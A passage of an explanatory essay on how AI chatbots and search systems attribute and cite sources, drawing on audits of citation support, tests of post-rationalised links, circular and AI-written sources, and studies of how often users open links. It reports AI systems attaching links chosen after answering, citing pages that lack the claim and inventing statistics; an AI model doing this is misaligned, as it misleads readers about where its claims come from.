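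If the researchers had pasted Smith's paper into the chat, failing to cite it would be plain carelessness. If the chatbot had found the paper through search, somebody could in principle trace the idea back to it. But when the idea comes from the model's memory, nobody involved can tell that it was Smith's, which is a new problem. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT stops the researchers from taking credit for the idea, but it doesn't credit Smith.

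The loss can affect readers as well. Suppose that García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981. Without Smith's name, readers wouldn't know to look for García's criticism or Müller's repair.

Earp and colleagues concede that a model's answer may not depend on a particular writer's work. A model has seen the Bible so often that the text's influence is hardly in question, but it might have arrived at Smith's idea even if she had never written. Influence functions are meant to settle such questions, but present evidence doesn't justify awarding or denying credit based on their results.

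Some scholars don't mind the loss. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026) quotes the philosopher Craig Warmke, who would rather influence what widely used models generate than receive $100 for the use of his work.

4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) accepts that provenance matters but denies that citations ever recorded it. Scholars must cite whoever published an idea first, even if they learned of it from someone else. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it, although Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and Yang may have known of his work. If that is right, academia never had a system for tracking where ideas come from, so language models haven't broken one.

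Berry argues in *Provenance Anxiety* that scholars have always assembled their ideas from half-remembered reading and conversation, and that complete attribution was a myth that helped universities distribute jobs and money. If we accept this, he says, the provenance problem "vanishes", and we can ask what to do with a text instead of who originated it. He suggests tracking how a text changes from version to version. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, similarly proposes a network linking people, models and texts. Such records could show that a paragraph came from a model, but not what the model drew on.

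Berry is persuasive about ideas, which often have too many sources to list, but his conclusion fits factual reports much less well. It matters who watched Tab and Presley, because the claim is only as reliable as those people's observations, and inventive use of the text can't replace them.

*Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) holds researchers responsible for every claim they take from a model and for crediting its original author. A researcher can do both without knowing how the model produced the claim. If a chatbot tells her that dolphins were first, she can find Reiss and Marino's 2001 article, read it and cite it. They then get credit, and her readers get a source they can check, even if the model's answer was a lucky guess.

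## Whether the cited page supports the claim

A chatbot that uses retrieval searches for sources and puts a link beside its sentence. The link saves the reader work only if the page states or implies what the sentence claims, a property researchers call citation support. Audits published in 2026 found that from about one in nine to more than nine in ten claims lacked support, depending on the system, the questions and how the auditors counted.

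### How a link comes to stand beside a sentence

When a model retrieves sources to answer a question, each step can go wrong. If the model leaves "non-primate" out of its search query about mirror tests, most of the results may be about chimpanzees. A paywall can stop software from fetching a page's text, and pages can change before a reader opens them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found support for only about half of the claims in Google's answers on climate and weather, mainly because the forecasts on the cited pages had changed before the researchers fetched the pages.

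Software that picks out the passages that look most relevant might keep the paragraph of the Deseret News report that describes the marks on the dolphins and drop the one with Gallup's doubts. The model may then combine two passages wrongly or add a detail from its training.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares the ways systems attach links. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the term for answering with retrieval.) Some systems write the whole answer and then search for pages that fit it. Others fetch pages before writing but still pick the links in a second search. In both designs the link can't show which page the model used, because the system chooses the link after writing the sentence. A system can also generate link markers along with the words, and these may reflect the pages the model used, but nothing guarantees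 it.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where errors enter in three open-source research agents. In these programs, some models search and take notes, and another assembles the final report. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to compare sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received. Its labels matched people's on 76 per cent of a sample of 50. Passages copied from a single page were faulty 4 to 6 per cent of the time. But when Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the pages from one search together, 62 per cent of the sentences had an error.

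Many errors in the final reports were citation failures rather than invented claims. In AI-Q's reports, about 31 per cent of the errors were claims that went beyond the material available to the model. In the rest, the material contained the claim but the link was missing or incomplete. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open. Most of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, were inventions, typically a made-up statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it. Readers can't tell a citation failure from an invented claim, because either way they can't use the citation to find the claim.

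Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information. The share of supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent on 50 tasks. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain is uncertain.

### Scoring an answer by hand

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that have become standard. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. To judge a sentence, an assessor puts "According to the cited pages" in front of it and decides whether the result is true. Sentences that make no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?", don't count.

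A system can score well on one measure while scoring badly on the other. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, it would have high recall but very low precision. A system that cited only one page, for a sentence the page clearly supported, would have perfect precision but low recall because its other sentences would have no citations.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. Here is an invented four-sentence answer, scored by these rules.

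| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bottlenose dolphins passed a mirror test in a study published in 2001. | Page A has all of this. Page B is about elephants. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The researchers marked and filmed the dolphins at the New York Aquarium. | Page C describes the marking and filming. Page D names the aquarium. | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
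| Both dolphins had been born in the wild. | Page A has nothing about where they were born. | No | 0 of 1 |
| An Asian elephant passed a similar test in 2006. | No citation | No | none |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. Auditors sometimes combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, called F1. Here F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55.

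The last sentence is true but lowers recall because it has no citation for the reader to open. An answer that said only "Elephants were the first" and linked to a web page with the same mistake would score 100 per cent on both measures.

### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues used these measures on four search engines that wrote answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They ran 1,450 queries on each in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence. Citations fully supported 68.7 per cent of Perplexity's sentences but 11.1 per cent of YouChat's.

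Annotators also rated how helpful the answers seemed, and the engines with lower precision got higher ratings. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on only four engines. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest ratings, apparently because it copied closely from its sources even when they didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

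### Audits from 2026

The newer audits, including the one by Xu and colleagues, judge with software, usually a language model, so they can check far more claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the answers at the top of its search results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents.

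| Audit | Systems | Sample | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 98,020 single claims from answers to trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast; people agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements from answers to health questions | HallOumi, a small classifier; people agreed with 81 of 100 verdicts | 47.1%, or an estimated 56.7% after correcting for the classifier's errors |
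| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models as research agents | 130 research questions | A language model, adjusted after people reviewed 50–100 verdicts | 39–77% for the leading models, 24–51% for three open ones |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit | 20 research tasks | GPT-5 mini | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% |

The first two rows describe the same product less than six months apart. Topic doesn't explain the gap in their results, since Xu and colleagues found even more support, 94.8 per cent, in their 74 answers about health. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used realistic patient questions with a median length of 31 words. But Agnoli and colleagues' results changed little when they kept only the shorter questions.

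The counting method also affects the result. Xu and colleagues split answers into single facts and accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues judged whole statements, which averaged roughly 40 words. If 95 per cent of single facts had support and each statement contained five, about 77 per cent of statements would pass, assuming that unsupported facts were spread at random. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier also rejected too many statements. When its result differed from people's judgement, the people had usually found support that it missed. Correcting for this puts the share of supported statements at 56.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from 45 to 69.

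The higher figure for trending searches isn't exact either, because Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 per cent. Most unsupported claims were absent from the cited pages, but 2.7 per cent of all claims contradicted those pages. For instance, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a flyby.

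Even so, the cited pages often did not support the answers to the patient questions. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages. A further 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual but had no citation. These count as failures in citation recall, and adding them to the cited statements lowers the corrected figure from 57 to about 40 per cent.

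In Onweller and colleagues' tests of research agents, over 94 per cent of the leading models' links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim for only 77 per cent of citations from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of these models, and 48 per cent from GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken both. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, mentions a similar result from SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers. Answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. The article also distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

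When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models confuse facts when combining too many pages. Their scoring may exaggerate the fall, because they judged each link separately. If a sentence needs two pages to support it, both links can fail, and an agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences.

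### Links that the model adds afterwards

Even a link that supports its sentence can mislead readers about where the sentence came from. Suppose a model learned in training that dolphins were first. It could write this without using any of the pages in its input, then link to one that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and causally affected it. A faithful answer and a post-rationalised one can be identical, so researchers have to run experiments to tell them apart.

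Wallat and colleagues devised a test with four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers see whether it now cites the altered passage.

If a model cites the passage it used, the added words shouldn't change its citations. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the researchers had picked the passage at random. It did so in 57 per cent of cases for passages it had classed as relevant but not cited, and in 55 per cent for passages it had already cited for something else.

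Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, noticed that these figures lack a control. A model may keep citing a passage it already cited, whether or not anyone adds words to it. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without the added words. Without them, the model cited the already-cited passages every time, so a high rate for those passages doesn't show that the added words had an effect.

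For passages the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero, so the added words accounted for the whole effect. They led the model to cite the passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. These rates are well below the 57 per cent found by Wallat and colleagues, but the model was different. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the new answers in which the copied words reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all new answers.

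In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

This shows that a few stray words can change which passage a model cites. It doesn't show that the model answered from memory, because the model might have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen the link by loosely matching the wording. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model instructed to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its answer.

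A more direct test would change the fact itself in the cited article. Wallat and colleagues describe this test but didn't run it. If a researcher changed "dolphins" to "seals" throughout the article and the model still answered "dolphins" with the same link, the answer could hardly have come from the article.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three research agents that other developers had built from the same small model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better at citing than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. This isn't surprising, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited.

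Outsiders can't alter the pages in Google's or OpenAI's systems, so the evidence about those products is indirect. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how many of an Overview's statements had support and how well it scored against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. These results fit a model that answers mostly from its training, but Agnoli and colleagues note that the training text may have included the same pages.

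*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compared answers with the text of the pages they cited. Perplexity cited about 16 pages per question and ChatGPT about 7, but the pages ChatGPT cited scored four times as high on an index based largely on shared wording. Shared wording doesn't prove that a page affected the answer, and an answer can take a fact from a page but phrase it differently. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined four Chinese chatbots and found that about 71 per cent of the contact details in their answers did not appear in the page text the researchers had collected. A reader trying to check a phone number might therefore not find it on the linked pages.

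### What a reader can still do with such a link

Khan and Bhuyan think post-rationalisation misleads a careful reader, who opens the page, finds the claim's wording there and is reassured. But in the Ledger case the page doesn't support the claim, and someone who read the plot summary would see four words that had nothing to do with the rest of it.

If the page supports the claim, a source check gives the user what she needs, even if the model added the link after writing the claim. Her belief can then rest on the page, as it can when the model answers from memory and she finds the article herself. Students often remember a fact and look up a reference for it before they hand in an essay, and the reference is still useful if it supports the fact.

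A cited page can support a false claim if the system chose the page to match an answer it had already produced. Suppose a search finds ten pages on mirror tests, of which eight say dolphins were first and two say elephants. A model that has already produced the answer "elephants" can link to one of the two, and a reader who opens the link will find the claim there. A model that had worked from all ten pages would probably have written "dolphins". A successful source check is therefore weaker evidence of truth when the link was added after the answer, because a false answer could have passed almost as easily. The reader can't see which way the system worked, but she can protect herself by looking for a second source or considering whether whoever wrote the page was in a position to know.

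Faithfulness matters more to a reader who never opens the link. If citations were reliably faithful, a link to a good journal would be some evidence that the sentence came from that journal. Because they aren't, she has reason to believe only that the system found the page and added a link to it.

### Accurate citations and missing facts

An answer can have perfect citations and still mislead by omission. For example, "Two bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test", with a link to the Deseret News report, would score 100 per cent on both measures but leave out the doubt Gallup expresses in the same report.

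To find omissions, an auditor needs to know what an answer should have contained. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians specified what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews, which earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6 per cent for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89 per cent of the lost points were for missing content and only 11 per cent for errors. Part of the shortfall is due to length, because the physicians wrote their criteria with somewhat longer answers in mind, but omitting a warning sign is just as unsafe in a short answer.

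Sometimes a cited page supports the claim, but the answer omits a fact the reader needs about the source. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by a paid affiliate. The review does recommend the product, but the reader takes it for an independent opinion.

Zhou and colleagues count a case as an omission only if the source has a relevant relationship to the product, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship affects how a reader should take the claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. If an auditor can't establish one of these points, the case stays unresolved, so failing to find a payment doesn't count as proof of independence. They have tested their software only on invented records. The tests show that it applies the rule correctly, but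 not how common such omissions are.

Opening the link will reveal an omission only if the missing fact is on the linked page, as Gallup's doubt is. The criticisms that Loth and colleagues reviewed in 2022 can't be in a newspaper report from 2001, so a reader could check every link in the answer and never learn of them. The physicians could recognise gaps because they had decided in advance what a good answer needed, whereas people usually ask a chatbot because they don't know what the answer should include.

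## Whether the cited page leads back to someone who was placed to know

In December 2025, a few hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, one of Google's AI Overviews stated that Paul had won. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that the Overview cited several pages, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The link would pass a test of citation support, but the fight hadn't started, so nobody was in a position to know the result.

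Usually somebody observed the event, and the cited page repeats their report. Such a page is still useful if it names its source, as the Deseret News report on the dolphins did. Many pages name no source, or name one that was also repeating someone else.

### Three links and one witness

News sites often republish each other's articles, with or without permission, and aggregators collect or summarise them. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), chatbots in an experiment by Columbia University's Tow Center sometimes linked to syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals. Even an accurate copy may lack later corrections, and if it omits the reporter's name, the reader can't tell who did the reporting.

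Suppose a chatbot says that a warehouse fire in a small town injured twelve people, and gives three links.

| Cited page | Where its figure came from |
|---|---|
| The website of a television station in the nearest city | The town newspaper's report, reworded |
| A news aggregator | The television station's page |
| An AI-written list of the year's industrial fires | The other two pages |

The answer links to pages from three organisations that all support it, but not to the town newspaper their figure came from. The newspaper's reporter got the figure from a fire officer, the only person in this chain who had counted the people leaving in ambulances. If the reporter misheard "two" as "twelve", all three pages repeat the mistake, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the newspaper's report. If the newspaper prints a correction the next day, the other pages may never change.

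Opening all three links might not reveal this, but the reader could notice that every page has the same quotation from the same officer, or that none mentions anyone else who counted. A page that added a figure from the hospital would provide a second witness, even if it copied everything else.

### Pages written by AI

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI answers link to pages that an AI system probably wrote. They took 712 questions that people had asked AI systems about politics, health and the environment, and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity each one through the ordinary web interface. About 91 per cent of the 2,848 responses had citations, which led to 26,266 different pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these pages, and ran it through Pangram, a program trained to tell AI writing from human writing. Pangram classed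 3,056 pages, or 16 per cent, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8 per cent, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3 per cent. Among the topics, it was highest for health.

The result depends on how often Pangram is wrong. The researchers tested it on 200 texts written by people before 2022 and 200 generated by recent models, and it made no mistakes. They then tried 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had exposed as AI-generated. If all of those articles were AI-generated, Pangram missed 31 per cent of them. At that rate, and with no false alarms, the true share among the cited pages would be about 23 per cent, compared with the published 16 per cent. A perfect score on 200 human texts doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent, but that would explain only a small part of the 16 per cent. The published figure is therefore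 probably too low, though nobody knows whether Pangram does as well on health advice or government pages as on the test texts.

An AI-written page can still lead to a witness. Pangram flagged as AI-written 44 of the 1,078 cited pages from PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles. A biologist who observed something in the laboratory may have asked a model to improve the English, and the article would still report what the biologist saw. Pangram also flagged all 28 cited pages from Factually, whose homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool". A reader who follows a link to Factually, however, goes from one model's answer to another's, and can trace the claim further only if the second answer names its sources.

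The reader may not realise this has happened. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none.

### When a claim comes back as its own source

Sometimes the source for a claim turns out to be an earlier repetition of the same claim. It could happen to the mistake about elephants like this:

1. Someone adds to an online encyclopedia, without a source, that elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror.
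2. A blogger reads this and repeats it.
3. An editor of the encyclopedia notices that the sentence has no source, finds the blog and cites it.
4. A chatbot states the claim and links to both pages.

The blog post and the encyclopedia page now both support the answer, and the encyclopedia page has a footnote. A reader could discover that the sourcing is circular only by comparing the blog post's date with the encyclopedia's editing history.

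AI writing makes such circles easier to produce, since a model can carry out the second step thousands of times. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI probably wrote passages in over 5 per cent of newly created Wikipedia articles. The paper warns that if Wikipedia accepts these passages, they will end up in the training data of later models.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, creates a simpler problem. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was using AI to generate Grokipedia's articles, partly from Wikipedia material, and that many of them cite Wikipedia. By early 2026, chatbots had begun to cite Grokipedia. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes a test by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that its content has also appeared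 in Claude's answers. If an answer links to both encyclopedias, one reference may be a rewrite of the other.

A claim can also begin with someone who knows it is false. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published posts about it. Within a week, eight of the ten AI search services they tracked had cited the posts.

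### Which sites the links lead to

If many answers rely on the same few websites, a mistake on one of them can reach a lot of readers. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single site gets nearly all of them. It was 0.68 for the four engines together. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8 per cent of all citations, with Wikipedia first, while 59 per cent of sites received only one. Concentration varies a good deal between services. In the experiment with the invented concept, the top 20 sites' share of ordinary citations ranged from 20.5 to 70.8 per cent.

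Less concentration may not be better for readers. Copilot had the lowest Gini index of the four engines, at 0.49, and by far the largest share of AI-written pages. Many of those pages came from obscure sites that the engines cited once or twice. A system that always linked to the original journal article would have a high index because it would repeatedly cite a few publishers.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, examined which kinds of site gain and lose when people move from ordinary search to AI answers. They used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, mostly around 2018, to compare five systems: ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model with and without web search.

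The researchers listed the 100 sites that each system cited most often, then divided the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. GPT-4o-mini with search and ordinary Google overlapped by 25 per cent, or about 40 shared sites. AI Overviews and ordinary Google overlapped by 68 per cent, or about 81 shared sites.

Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27 per cent of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search, against about 10 per cent for Google's two systems. News sites made up 7 per cent, against roughly 2 per cent. Social media and forums made up only 0.1 per cent, against 13.4 per cent in ordinary Google results and 8.5 per cent in AI Overviews.

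This change has mixed effects for someone trying to reach an original source. Encyclopedias compile what other people have reported, so a reader who follows a link to one always has at least one more step to take, although a good article has footnotes that show where to go next. Forum posts are less reliable on the whole, but some come from people who took the drug or saw the fire in question. AI Overviews seem to have taken little from the forums and social media they cited. Huang and colleagues estimated how far each cited page supported the claims in the answer, and forum and social media pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them. A reader who sees a link to a forum may therefore think that an answer draws on first-hand accounts when they contributed very little to it.

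The overlap is smaller still for individual pages. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages that ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned for 7,439 queries in December 2025. AI Overviews shared 18 per cent of their pages with ordinary Google results, and Gemini shared 16 per cent. The two AI systems shared only 11 per cent with each other, although Google makes both. Part of the difference is due to chance, especially for Gemini. When the researchers ran the same query twice, the two lists overlapped by 78 per cent for ordinary Google, 66 per cent for AI Overviews and 46 per cent for Gemini.

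Google and Bing, both ordinary search engines, overlapped even less on a sample of 100 queries than Google did with either AI system on the full set. A small overlap therefore doesn't mean that the AI systems choose worse pages.

### Places with one reporter, or none

Only one reporter covered the warehouse fire because the town had only one newspaper. Someone quoted by CJR points out that the only publication covering four counties is "the only game in town" when anyone asks an AI system about the area. A reader looking for corroboration will mostly find copies of the same reports.

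Where no newspaper is left, there may be no first-hand account behind the page an AI answer cites. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, whose research CJR describes, found that questions about such places, such as about crime in a particular county, produced shorter and less specific AI Overviews that relied heavily on large databases and aggregators. Those sources may be enough for some questions. The police database is the original source for how many burglaries the police recorded, but it won't contain what the council said about them at a meeting that no reporter attended.

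Some local newspapers fill the gap with AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) finds more AI-generated text in local papers than in national ones. Much of it is routine, and at one large owner, Advance Publications, 81 per cent of weather reports involved AI. A model can write up an official forecast without losing the original source, but it can't attend a council meeting and report what happened there.

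Outside rich countries, answers may also rely on foreign outlets for local events. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) put questions about 1,901 events in nine countries to three search engines and four language models, which newer models have since overtaken. When the questions were asked in the local language from inside the country, 41.3 per cent of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. A domestic outlet is more likely to have had somebody at the scene, but the study sorted outlets by country, and a foreign news agency may well have a correspondent there. More than half of the outlets in ordinary search were also foreign, so the models' shortfall is small by comparison.

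### Whether ordinary search does better

None of these audits traced claims to the person who first reported them, so they allow only an indirect comparison between AI answers and ordinary search.

Some of the evidence favours ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary search was more likely than AI Overviews or Gemini to return pages from government and educational institutions, which often hold the original record. They also found 21 large publishers, including Nature, Reuters and the BBC, that appeared in ordinary results but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 had used a setting to stop Google from using their pages for Gemini. If a study appeared in Nature, Gemini could therefore link only to a copy elsewhere or to someone else's account of it.

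Other results favour AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that half of the links on Google's first page led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 per cent of the links in AI Overviews. They also used expert and public ratings to score sites' credibility from 0 to 1. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the whole first page. But the top result alone averaged 0.78, slightly better than the Overviews shown with it, and the top three together were also slightly ahead. Someone who opens only the first few results can therefore ignore the Overview without ending up with less credible sources on average. Credibility is also a rather poor guide to originality, because a respected newspaper can repeat another paper's story, and a bystander's phone video may be the best record of a fire.

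Before it had AI Overviews, Google was already placing featured snippets, which are passages copied from a single page, above its results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the two on 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, and found that snippets linked to commercial sources more often than AI Overviews did.

On this evidence, ordinary search is probably slightly better at reaching institutions and publishers that produce original reports, at least in the top results. But a link to the original is useful whichever system supplies it, because an answer may leave out what the reader needs. In a test described in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), three AI systems looked for an estimate in a study's supplementary material. All three found the study, and one identified the right table, but none gave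 the estimate. A reader with a link to the study could look it up in the table.

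## How often people open sources, compared with web search

Researchers have studied how often people open sources through surveys, observation, browsing logs and experiments. The better studies mostly agree that people visit fewer pages after a search when an AI system has already answered the question. This doesn't necessarily mean that people check answers less than they used to, because most of these studies can't distinguish opening a search result to find an answer from opening a citation to check one.

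### Asking people and watching them

The weakest evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they would do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey that Ipsos ran for AOP, a publishers' association. Among ChatGPT users, 26 per cent said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Saying that one would click takes no effort, and the click rates in logs of actual browsing are much lower.

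Watching people gives better evidence, though it can change what they do. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews* describes a usability study from March and April 2025. Sixty-nine Americans each did eight Google searches, such as finding out why artificial sweeteners might cause health problems, and talked through their actions while software recorded their screens. On phones, 19 per cent clicked a citation in an Overview. On desktop computers, people clicked something inside the Overview 7.4 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of sessions with an Overview, they opened a second ordinary result "to be sure", which is closer to corroboration than anything a count of clicks can show.

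These rates are probably too high for everyday searching. Participants knew someone would watch the recording, and they had to announce and justify a final answer. The coders also logged only the parts of the page that held someone's attention for about five seconds, so the figures leave out people who barely glanced at an Overview. The article gives inconsistent figures for the fall in clicks to other websites, first two thirds on desktop and almost half on phones, and later half and a third. Two marketing firms sponsored the article.

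In a smaller study from the same newsletter, Indig and Johnson (2025) watched 37 people use AI Mode. Participants rarely clicked through to other sites, and only when they were ready to buy or book something.

### A month of browsing by 900 Americans

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who let an app log the pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 per cent of these produced an AI summary.

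| What people did after seeing the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The logs contained web addresses and times but not what was on the screen, so Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary and what links it had. If the next page a person had visited matched one of the links, Pew counted a click. A person who clicked a result that had disappeared by April would count as having left Google for some other site.

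This probably makes all the click rates too low, and the 1 per cent figure may be the most affected. Grossman and colleagues found that the links in AI Overviews changed more between two runs of a query than ordinary results did, and Pew collected only the first three links in each summary. However, a click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results was counted towards the summary, which raises the figure. Even if the true rate were two or three times as high, people would be opening a cited source on only a small minority of visits.

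It is harder to tell whether the summaries caused the difference in ordinary clicks, because Google doesn't add them at random. They appeared for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more, and 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a bank wants to visit its website and will click with or without a summary, but a person asking what year a film came out may have been content with a line of text before AI summaries existed.

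Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to address this by reanalysing the same data with a statistical model that allows for the length and wording of the query and for some people clicking more than others. The association remained, and for a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking a result were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. But the model can't account for every difference between searches, and they make no causal claim.

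### Hiding the summaries at random

To find out what summaries do, somebody has to remove them for some people and not for others. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a browser extension. In January 2026 they recruited Americans who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and checked their browsing history to exclude people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. The extension recorded up to two weeks of browsing for each of the 1,065 participants, though some uninstalled it early. It assigned each of them at random to one of these conditions:

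- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. When Google sent one, the extension deleted it and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got AI Mode whenever they searched.

Over 95 per cent of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42 per cent of which triggered an Overview. The extension could detect an Overview even when it hid it from the user, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that triggered one in both groups.

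| Searches | Clicks to other websites per search, Overview shown | The same, Overview hidden | Searches with no such click, Overview shown | The same, Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | not given | not given |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | not given | not given |
| No Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

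So Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38 per cent on the searches where they appeared. The bottom row is a check on the method. The extension had no Overview to hide on those searches, so the groups should have behaved alike, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Overviews also had no detectable effect on the number of searches per person. Among those who stayed for the full two weeks, people with Overviews made about 16 clicks from searches that triggered one, compared with between 23 and 24 for people without them.

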